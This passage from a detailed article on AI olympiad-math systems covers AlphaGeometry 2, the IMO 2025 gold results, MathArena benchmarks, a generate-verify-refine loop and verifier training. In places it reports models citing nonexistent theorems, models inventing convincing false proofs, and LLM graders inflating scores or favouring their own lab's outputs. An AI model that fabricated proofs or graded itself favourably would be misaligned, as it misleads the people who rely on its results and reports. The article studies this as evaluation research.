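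Much of the gain came from the wider language, which added moving points, "find the angle" questions, and linear equations between angles or distances. Problem 4 of 2024 is about the sum of two angles, so the first version could not have stated it. The language still cannot express inequalities, solid geometry or a variable number of points. The second version solved 42 of the 44 problems it could express.

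The engine also became over 300 times faster, with its running time on a 25-problem test falling from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. It can also now handle two names for one point, which permits a common olympiad trick. To prove that the intersection X of two lines lies on a circle, a solver can define X′ as a point where the first line meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on the second line. Then X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

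The new language model is based on Gemini and was trained on about 300 million generated theorems, half of them with auxiliary points. Its predecessor saw only the problem, but the new model also receives a list of facts the engine has already derived, facts that would follow if the goal were true, and facts that only appear true from measurements of the diagram. Unlike AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 uses no reinforcement learning.

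Finally, AlphaGeometry 2 now runs several searches in parallel. They differ in whether they add one point or several at a time, and in how deep and wide they search. When an attempt fails, the system saves any new facts about the original points for the other searches to use. For example, if one search adds a midpoint and uses it to prove that four of the original points lie on a circle, the others can use the circle without finding the midpoint. A single search solved 38 of the 50 problems, and the combination solved 42.

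### Problem 4 of 2024

The problem starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incircle, the circle that touches all three sides, has centre I. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB does. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that

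∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

In a triangle with AB = 3, AC = 4 and BC = 5, for example, the two angles are about 161.6° and 18.4°.

Midpoints and incentres are hard to use together because a midpoint gives information about lengths, while the incentre mostly gives information about angles. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, contestants would typically fall back on trigonometry or complex numbers, which the engine doesn't have.

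AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI such that ∠AEB = 90°. Write α, β and γ for the triangle's angles at A, B and C. With E in place, half of the problem takes four steps:

- Because of the right angle, E lies on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is L. So LA = LE, and ∠ALE is twice ∠ABE, which makes it β.
- It is well known that PI = PC, and ∠IPC is also β because it stands on the same arc as ∠ABC. Triangles ALE and IPC are therefore both isosceles with the same angle at the top, so they are similar, and AL/PC = AE/IC.
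- CI and XI bisect the angles that BC makes with two parallel lines. These angles add up to 180°, so their halves add up to 90°, and ∠CIX = 90°. Triangle CXI thus has a right angle at I and γ/2 at C. Triangle AIE has a right angle at E and γ/2 at A, so these two are similar as well, and AE/IC = AI/CX.
- Together, AL/PC = AI/CX. The angles between these sides, ∠LAI and ∠PCX, are both α/2. So triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.

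The midpoint L only becomes useful in the first step, where E turns it into the centre of a circle.

The same argument with B and C exchanged gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP. A person would probably add a second point on the line CI here, but AlphaGeometry 2 used only E and derived the remaining similarity from further ratios. Adding the two results shows that ∠KIL equals the sum of the angles at X and Y in triangle PXY. The third angle of that triangle is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

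Another point also works in place of E. TongGeometry, a system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, used the reflection of A in I. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* that the official solution uses the same reflection.

### How much of the work the engine does

The engine makes every deduction, but the results of the two AlphaGeometry papers allow a fairly direct comparison to judge how much the language model contributes. The 30 problems in the first column are those that the first version's language could express.

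| System | Solved of 30 | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| First engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 | – |
| First engine with rules written by people | 18 | – |
| First AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Second engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

(The human averages count partial marks, so that 4 points out of 7 are worth 0.57 of a problem.)

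The objection is largely right for easier problems. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first AlphaGeometry on 225 problems from various olympiads, the engine alone accounted for 72.5% of its successes. But the objection is wrong about auxiliary points on the IMO problems, because AlphaGeometry 2 needed them for 26 of its 42 solutions.

But the model is not especially good at picking the right point. When Chervonyi and colleagues used only its most likely suggestion each time, without a search, it solved 2 of the 26 problems. With 32 suggestions it solved 9. The rest took a large search, which is practical only because the engine can test each suggestion quickly.

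There is also some evidence that a neural network isn't necessary. The system in the third row solved its 18 problems with fixed templates of the form "if you see this configuration, add that point". *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a more flexible rule. Its program, HAGeo, measures the diagram and looks for midpoints, reflections, feet of perpendiculars and intersections that also lie on another line or circle. It also adds some random points. The survey *AI for Mathematics* places the result at gold-medal level, like AlphaGeometry 2. So the first AlphaGeometry's lead over human rules probably reflects the limits of those particular rules as much as the strength of language models.

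### Geometry systems since 2024

TongGeometry solved all 30 problems of the older test set, each within 38 minutes on a machine with one consumer graphics card. Without its second model, which estimates how many steps remain, it solved 28. It also generated 6.7 billion new problems that require auxiliary points, using statistics from 196 olympiad problems. Its developers submitted ten of the new problems to competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a 2024 Beijing contest that feeds into the selection of the Chinese team, and two made an American shortlist. The work appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in January 2026. Holly Chik's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that the developers claim the system beats an average gold medallist only on this test set, not at geometry in general.

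InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the language model quite differently. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At each step, the model reasons in prose, then either adds a point or has the engine try to prove an intermediate claim. It continues from the engine's response, for up to 200 steps. This is closer to how people work on geometry, since they often use a failed guess to choose the next one.

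With 256 attempts per problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, including everything AlphaGeometry 2 solved and the two problems that system could express but not solve. Without the intermediate claims, the score fell to 35. The training problems became harder as the model improved, and using the same problems in random order lowered the score to 38.

Zhao and colleagues stress that they used only 13,000 training examples, 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's number. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since their model had already learned a great deal of mathematics before this training. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) also started from a model trained on mathematics, and it solved 22 of the older 30 problems using 100,000 generated problems as training data, far fewer than the first AlphaGeometry needed. Its experiments suggest that general ability alone was not enough to guide an engine. Two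 general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, added little when they suggested the auxiliary points, and most of the problems they solved needed at most one point.

Newer general models can solve geometry problems without the engine. OpenAI's o1 and an early reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 problems in Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison. But at the 2025 contest, Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model each wrote complete prose solutions to five problems, including Problem 2, the geometry problem. According to Moshkov and colleagues, these solutions earned full credit. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved Problem 2, in 20 seconds, and this time Gemini translated the problem from prose. In tests on the 44 older problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express, the automatic translation had worked for 33.

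## Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model at IMO 2025

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold by one point, two language models each scored 35 of 42 on the new IMO problems, exactly the gold cutoff, without using a formal language or a proof checker. They were an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an unnamed experimental model from OpenAI. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 completely and scored zero on Problem 6. Of the 630 students, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with two of the OpenAI researchers.

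Unlike the 2024 systems, both models read the same problem statements as the students, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the two sessions of four and a half hours.

| | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's experimental model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on Problems 1 to 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 |
| Tools or internet | None | None |
| Help aimed at the contest | Curated solutions, general hints on IMO problems | None, according to the company |
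| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |
| Announcement | 21 July | 19 July |

### What the two companies disclosed

Google's account comes mainly from *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini works on several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. For the contest version, Google added reinforcement learning on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and included some general advice on IMO problems in its instructions. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Gemini trained on these solutions or could consult them during the contest.

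Google did not publish the hints, the number of parallel attempts, how the system combined them, or how much computing power it used. Google also didn't explain how it scored proofs during training, which is perhaps the most important omission, since there was no Lean kernel to check them. Thang Luong, who led the technical work, told Axios (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025) that the contest model was "very close to the main Gemini model" that Google already offered.

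OpenAI's core team was Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and the final push took only a couple of months. Few colleagues expected it to work. Brown offered a bet on gold about two months before the contest, and another researcher thought the chance was below one in three.

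OpenAI's central idea was reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Earlier reasoning models had mostly trained on questions with short answers, which a program can check against a key. On the AIME, an American contest, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Proofs can't be checked this way. Wei had a technique that improved results on hard-to-verify tasks, but OpenAI hasn't described it. Hsu told Scientific American that the project involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", so presumably a model judged the proofs in training.

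OpenAI also raised test-time compute from minutes of thinking to hours and ran many lines of work in parallel, with what Brown called a multi-agent component. He declined to go into detail.

The two methods may have been more alike than the announcements suggest, since both relied on reinforcement learning for proofs and on parallel attempts. OpenAI emphasised generality more and said it had no techniques made specifically for the IMO, but Brown said the team had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Without more information from either company, it's hard to tell how much more specialised Google's model was.

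When asked why OpenAI had not used Lean, Wei said that people can approach far more of the world with informal reasoning than they can formalise. Brown disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that informal checking had overtaken formal verification. He expected general models to work well with formal tools, much as mathematicians do with Lean today. Google also said it was continuing to develop AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

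### Problem 3 and the two proofs

Problem 3 calls a function f from the positive integers to the positive integers *bonza* if, for all positive integers a and b,

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a),

where the last term is f(b) raised to the power f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function and every n. The answer is 4.

The condition holds for every a and b, so one can learn a lot by substituting well-chosen values. The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) does this in the following steps:

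- Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. So for a prime p, f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
- Suppose f(p) > 1 for some prime p. By Fermat's little theorem, xᵖ and x leave the same remainder on division by p. Setting a = p then shows that f(b) and b leave the same remainder on division by p, for every b.
- If there are infinitely many such primes, all of them divide f(b) − b. Only 0 has infinitely many prime divisors, so f(b) = b for every b.
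- If there are finitely many, at least one, let M be their product. Every other prime q has f(q) = 1, so by the second step q leaves remainder 1 on division by M. Suppose M is greater than 2, and take a prime factor of M − 1. It doesn't divide M, so it is one of the other primes and must leave remainder 1. But it lies strictly between 1 and M, which is a contradiction. So M = 2.
- If there are no such primes, f(n) is always 1. If 2 is the only one, f(n) is always a power of 2, and is 1 when n is odd. For even n, setting a = n and b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) ≤ 4n. With n = 4, for example, 3⁴ − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5, so f(4) is at most 16.

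To show that no smaller constant works, the proof gives a function that reaches the bound: f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n.

The step with M − 1 is the most inventive part. At the same point, Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, chooses a large prime with a suitable remainder, which exists "say by Dirichlet". Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions is much more advanced, and students usually meet it at university. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reports that Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician who worked on the Google system, praised a "brilliant observation" that used only elementary number theory on a problem where many contestants used graduate-level ideas. The article doesn't identify the problem, but this step fits the description. The shortcut is neat but of a fairly familiar kind, since Euclid's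 proof that there are infinitely many primes also builds a number out of known primes and then looks at its prime factors.

OpenAI's proof follows the same path as Google's with minor variations, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The writing is very different. Both proofs need to show that no odd prime can divide f(n) when 2 is the only special prime. If an odd prime r did divide f(n), then setting a = n and b = r would make r a divisor of rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. OpenAI's model ends this step with "r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." Google's proof, which calls the prime q, ends it with "This is impossible as q | n implies q | qⁿ".

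Google's sentence is easier to read, but its reason is slightly wrong, since q divides qⁿ whether or not q divides n. OpenAI's version reads like rough notes but gives exactly the right reason, and neither would lose a point for this step.

Google's full solution to Problem 3 takes a little over two pages. Wei told Scientific American that some of OpenAI's solutions run five to ten pages, and he saw the absence of mistakes over that length as a sign of progress. He was less proud of the style, which he called "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but posted the originals for transparency. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one reader thought the clipped sentences resembled the private reasoning of other models after a lot of reinforcement learning. If so, the style comes from training that rewarded correct results and did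 little to encourage readability.

### Problem 1 and spatial intuition

Human and machine solutions differed more on the easiest problem of the year. The problem concerns a triangular array of points with n points along each side, where n is at least 3. Exactly n straight lines must cover all the points, and solvers must find how many of these lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

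Chen counts the 3(n − 1) points on the triangle's outer edge. A line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them. If none of the n lines ran along a side, 2n would have to be at least 3n − 3, so n could be at most 3. For n ≥ 4, some line therefore covers a whole side. Removing that line leaves the same problem for a triangle one size smaller. Repeating this leaves only n = 3, which is quick to check.

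Gemini instead removed all the non-sunny lines at once. It used some algebra to prove that these must be the outermost lines, which leaves k sunny lines to cover a triangle of side k. The same count of edge points then shows that k is at most 3. For k = 2, three points remain and no sunny line can cover two of them, so two lines are not enough.

Epoch AI sees the algebra as a workaround, because a person can see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle, while the models needed paragraphs to prove it. Readers who compared the solutions in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* were more favorable to Gemini. One found its approach less intuitive than the usual one but much neater, and another said it handles k = 2 more cleanly than the argument most people would use. Epoch AI's view and the readers' view both seem fair, since Gemini may have lacked the geometric intuition but proved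 a good general statement instead.

### How hard the five problems were

Evan Chen was one of the coordinators who marked Problem 3 (vEnhance, 2025, *IMO 2024 and 2025*). He started solving it at 5 a.m. and had a full written solution by 6. He usually feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours, so he knew immediately that the medal cutoffs would be high.

Chen also rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale, where 50 means "brutal". Chen rated the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals revealed little about new abilities. In May, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether prose systems had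 caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

This is a good argument about difficulty, but it is less relevant to reliability, as Epoch AI itself accepts. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions had to be free of gaps. Doing this five times out of five without a formal checker was new, even on problems of medium difficulty.

### Problem 6: covering a grid with rectangles

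In Problem 6, the solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The natural first try is to put the holes along a diagonal. Each row then needs one tile to the left of the hole and one to the right, except the first and last rows, which need only one tile each. The total is 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048.

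If the holes lie on the diagonal, the minimum is 4048 tiles. There are 2024 squares just above the diagonal and 2024 just below it. Any rectangle that contains two of these squares also contains a hole, so each square needs its own tile. This argument only works for this one arrangement of holes, so it doesn't prove that 4048 is the answer to the problem.

The 4 × 4 grid already shows that another arrangement can do better. The diagonal needs six tiles. The following tiling, based on the one in *IMO 2025 Q6*, uses five. Each letter is a tile and each dot a hole:

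```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The tile C touches a hole on each of its four sides. The same idea works for any grid whose side is a square number k². On a 9 × 9 grid, where k = 3, it uses twelve tiles instead of sixteen:

```
E E . F F F G G G
E E A A A . G G G
E E A A A B B B .
H . A A A B B B I
H C C C . B B B I
H C C C D D D . I
. C C C D D D J J
K K K . D D D J J
K K K L L L . J J
```

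The middle has (k − 1)² square tiles, each k × k, arranged like a slightly rotated chessboard with holes at the corners. Another 4(k − 1) tiles fill the edges. Since 2025 = 45², k is 45, and the grid needs 44² = 1936 square tiles and 4 × 44 = 176 edge tiles, or 2112 in total.

Finding the 4 × 4 tiling isn't enough to guess the best tiling of larger grids. *IMO 2025 Q6* starts from the belief that the diagonal is optimal and tries to prove it, then finds the five-tile block and builds larger grids out of such blocks. This gives 25 tiles for a 16 × 16 grid, but the best tiling has 21. The paper's final answer for the 2025 × 2025 grid is wrong.

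A proof also has to show that no arrangement needs fewer than 2112 tiles. Go down the rows and write down which column each hole is in. This gives the numbers from 1 to 2025 in some order. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence one can pick out of this list, without changing the order, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that a × b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The harder part is to show that every tiling needs at least

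2025 + a + b − 3

tiles. For the diagonal, a = 2025 and b = 1, which gives 4048. In the best arrangement, a and b are both 45, which gives 2112.

Only six contestants got full marks on the problem and another 55 got partial marks, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a blog post named after Google's announcement.

OpenAI's model worked on Problem 6 for a long time and then returned "No answer". Hsu said that the team had used a lot of compute on it, and that the model's working repeatedly included remarks like "Seems hard". Wei found the result encouraging because earlier models would have made up a convincing proof. Admitting failure did not improve the model's IMO score, since a wrong proof loses no points and could even have earned one, but it matters a lot to a mathematician who would otherwise have to check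 the proof. This was a single case, and Brown claimed only that the model admitted failure "more frequently" than its predecessors.

Google's published solutions stop at Problem 5. Jung said Deep Think had gone wrong on Problem 6 from the start. According to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, it assumed that the answer was at least 10, and Jung said "that is not true to begin with". But the reported assumption is true, because the correct answer is 2112. Jung's comment would fit if Deep Think had assumed a minimum that was too high, such as 4048, but this is a guess.

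### The dispute over the announcements

OpenAI published its result on Saturday, 19 July, at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. Google published its result on Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then wrote that his company hadn't announced on Friday because the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said Google now had permission to publish.

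According to other accounts, the requested delay was about a week. Harmonic, a company that had entered a formal prover, said that the Board had asked participants to wait until 28 July. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* had heard the same from a friend. The commenter also quoted a Problem 6 coordinator as saying that the IMO's jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's early announcement "rude and inappropriate", but the quotation is second-hand. The same commenter claimed that OpenAI had published before the closing ceremony.

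Brown disputed this. In statements that Willison reproduces, he said that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a formal version of the contest, in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working in natural language, and according to Brown the IMO never offered it a natural-language option.

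These accounts are mostly consistent. The IMO agreed on a longer wait with the companies cooperating with it, which did not include OpenAI. There is no sign that OpenAI broke a promise. However, it could have asked the organisers what they had agreed with the other companies, and by announcing first it took much of the attention from Google and the students.

The choice also affected how much outsiders could verify. Wei said that three former medallists, whom OpenAI had hired, marked each proof and agreed unanimously. For Google, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Official grading also drew a complaint from one coordinator, who said that company representatives had asked for marks on the spot at the closing party. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But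 Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of compute or the absence of human help. Both companies' scores are fairly safe because anyone can read the proofs, but outsiders have only the companies' word for the conditions under which the models produced them.

### What became of the models

Google planned to give a version of its contest model to mathematicians and other trusted testers, and then to subscribers of its most expensive plan. The public version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, was a different model from the one that scored gold, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch AI ran the public version six times on an older IMO problem that AlphaProof had failed to solve, and it was wrong every time. Google later used a successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, in a research agent called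 Aletheia. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes how Aletheia generates, verifies and revises solutions, and reports that it solved some open mathematical problems.

OpenAI did not release its experimental model or include it in GPT-5, which came out shortly after the contest. Wei's team wanted to build the methods into later models. In February 2026, the company tried a newer internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes this work as building on the IMO result.

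The conditions were looser than at the IMO. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and thought at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially believed its proof for the second problem was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

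## Public models and the generate-verify-refine loop

The public could not use the two models that scored 35 points in July 2025. Later that month, two researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, had solved the same five problems, and they published their prompts. Their method is a generate-verify-refine loop in which the model writes a proof, checks it for errors, and revises it until it finds none.

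### What public models scored without the loop

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, tests models on new contests within hours or days. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's test of six public models on IMO 2025.

Each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem, then judged them in a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time. Two human graders marked each winning proof using a scheme written by MathArena's experts. The team ran the whole procedure four times, so each model's score is based on 24 graded proofs selected from 768.

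| Model | Total (of 42) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

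GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score among the models that were already public. A bronze medal required 19 points. These models scored almost no points on Problem 2, the geometry problem that AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 20 seconds.

Grok 4 often gave a final answer with no explanation, while Gemini tended to cite theorems that don't exist when it couldn't find a proof. One grader looked at some of the drafts that lost in the tournament and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. So the models already had some ability to distinguish better proofs from worse ones. But a tournament only selects from the 32 drafts, so the winner will have a gap if they all do.

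### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, let the model repair its drafts as well as choose among them. A single model does all the work, in separate requests with different instructions:

1. The model writes a solution. The instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer, and tell a model that can't find a full proof to present only the partial results it can prove.
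2. The model gets its own draft back and tries to improve it.
3. In the role of verifier, the model goes through the proof step by step and lists every problem it finds, without fixing any.
4. The model can then review this list and delete complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. The model rewrites the proof in response to the list, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep turning up.

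The second step exists because Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request. Huang and Yang found that the first attempt almost always used them all, and even a trivial fact can take the model a few thousand tokens to prove. A second request gives it another 32,768 tokens to continue.

The verifier sorts the problems it finds in a proof into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument. The instructions give the example of inferring that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 3 > 2 and 5 > 1 because 3 − 5 is less than 2 − 1. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a proper argument. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues checking, so a single list of problems can cover the whole proof.

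The verifier can also be wrong. If the model rejects one of the verifier's error reports in step 5, its instructions encourage it to reword the passage to make the same misunderstanding less likely. Huang and Yang compare this to peer review, where a referee's mistake can still lead to a clearer paper.

With web search, code and all other tools switched off, the pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang set this against MathArena's baselines of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. (They give their own result as about 85.7%, but five complete solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. Their baseline for Grok 4 is also higher than the 5.0 points in MathArena's paper, which is 11.9%. The reason for the difference is unclear.)

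The comparison has two weaknesses. Human experts graded the baseline proofs, while Huang and Yang published their proofs in full but report no outside grading. The baseline also had a fixed number of drafts, while the pipeline could start over as often as needed, so some of the improvement may come from more computing rather than from the loop itself.

A test by MathArena is better evidence. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experienced members of the MathArena team wrote the marking schemes and reviewed each other's grading.

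### The hints on Problems 1 and 2

In their first experiments, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints on two of the five problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and coordinate geometry for Problem 2. These hints may have made the problems easier. The first reveals quite a lot, because the usual human solution, which shrinks the triangle one side at a time, is a proof by induction. The second reveals less, since coordinates are a common fallback in olympiad geometry.

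Huang and Yang reply that such general hints contain no insight into the particular problem and only narrow the search. When they removed the hints and changed nothing else, they still got correct solutions to both problems, but with more computation. The final version of their paper has hint-free solutions to all five problems from all three models. This is convincing evidence that the pipeline didn't need the hints. How much they helped is less clear, because Huang and Yang don't say how much more computation was used without them.

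### Why checking helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose a model writes 100 proofs of a hard problem and 10 are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct proof 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if the pipeline requires a proof to pass the verifier once or five times.

| | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
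|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| Five passes | 5.9 | 0.03 | 99.5% |
| Five passes, with a blind spot | 5.9 | 5.9 | 50% |

Most proofs that pass one check are still wrong. The chance of passing five checks is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, for a wrong proof and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a correct one. The pipeline therefore discards about four in ten correct proofs, but it can generate more.

Refinement then increases the number of correct proofs. If each round of corrections fixed a fifth of the drafts that were still wrong and introduced no errors into the correct ones, about 90 of the 100 would be correct after ten rounds.

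The second row assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent, so if it misses an error once, it will probably catch it the next time. Huang and Yang found that this was mostly true of critical errors. Their verifier seldom missed one, and when it did, another run would very likely catch it. They did not measure how often this happened.

The last row shows the result without independence, where 10 of the 90 wrong proofs contain an error that the verifier can't detect, so it treats them like correct ones. Half of the accepted proofs are wrong, and more passes don't help because they remove correct proofs and these wrong ones at the same rate. This is a particular risk when one model both writes and checks the proofs, since it may make the same mistake in both roles.

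Problem 6, which the pipeline failed to solve with any of the three models, may be an example. Gemini started from the obvious answer of 4048 tiles and tried to prove that no tiling uses fewer. Its attempted proof includes the claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The 4 × 4 tiling in the previous section is a counterexample, because tile C is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. A model that misses such a tile while writing the proof may well miss it while checking.

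Once Gemini had settled on 4048, it was trying to prove a false statement, which the loop handles poorly. Dekoninck and colleagues altered theorems from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model did well if it rejected the statement or reported that it had no proof. The team then added a short version of Huang and Yang's loop, with at most two rounds of criticism and revision.

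| Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% |

The loop helped two of the three models, but all three still scored poorly, mainly because they kept trying to repair their proofs instead of checking whether the statement was true. Newer models do much better even without the loop. In 168 responses on a later version of the test, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement.

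The loop also depends on how good the verifier is, and in early 2025 most models were bad at grading proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade olympiad proofs. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, still inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the human grades but favoured the work of OpenAI models. A loop that used o3-mini as its verifier would have accepted many wrong proofs.

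Models still had room to improve as graders in October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and compared the grades given by 20 models and human experts. Two experts gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and came within one point on 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and no model agreed with the experts that closely.

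Some of the weakness comes from how people use the models. In Ospanov and colleagues' method, a model argues for each possible score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, with more ratings for the scores that look most plausible. This improved agreement with the experts by 26% over an earlier grading method, without changing the model.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the verifier

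Huang and Yang changed only the instructions given to existing models. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for the loop, along with a description of the training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training was necessary because a model that learns only from final answers can get the right answer by bad reasoning and doesn't learn to tell whether a proof is valid.

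The team collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample. They gave 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fundamentally flawed proofs.

The verifier learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. For each proof, it wrote an analysis of the problems it found and then gave its own score s′. If the experts' score was s, its reward was

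1 − |s′ − s|,

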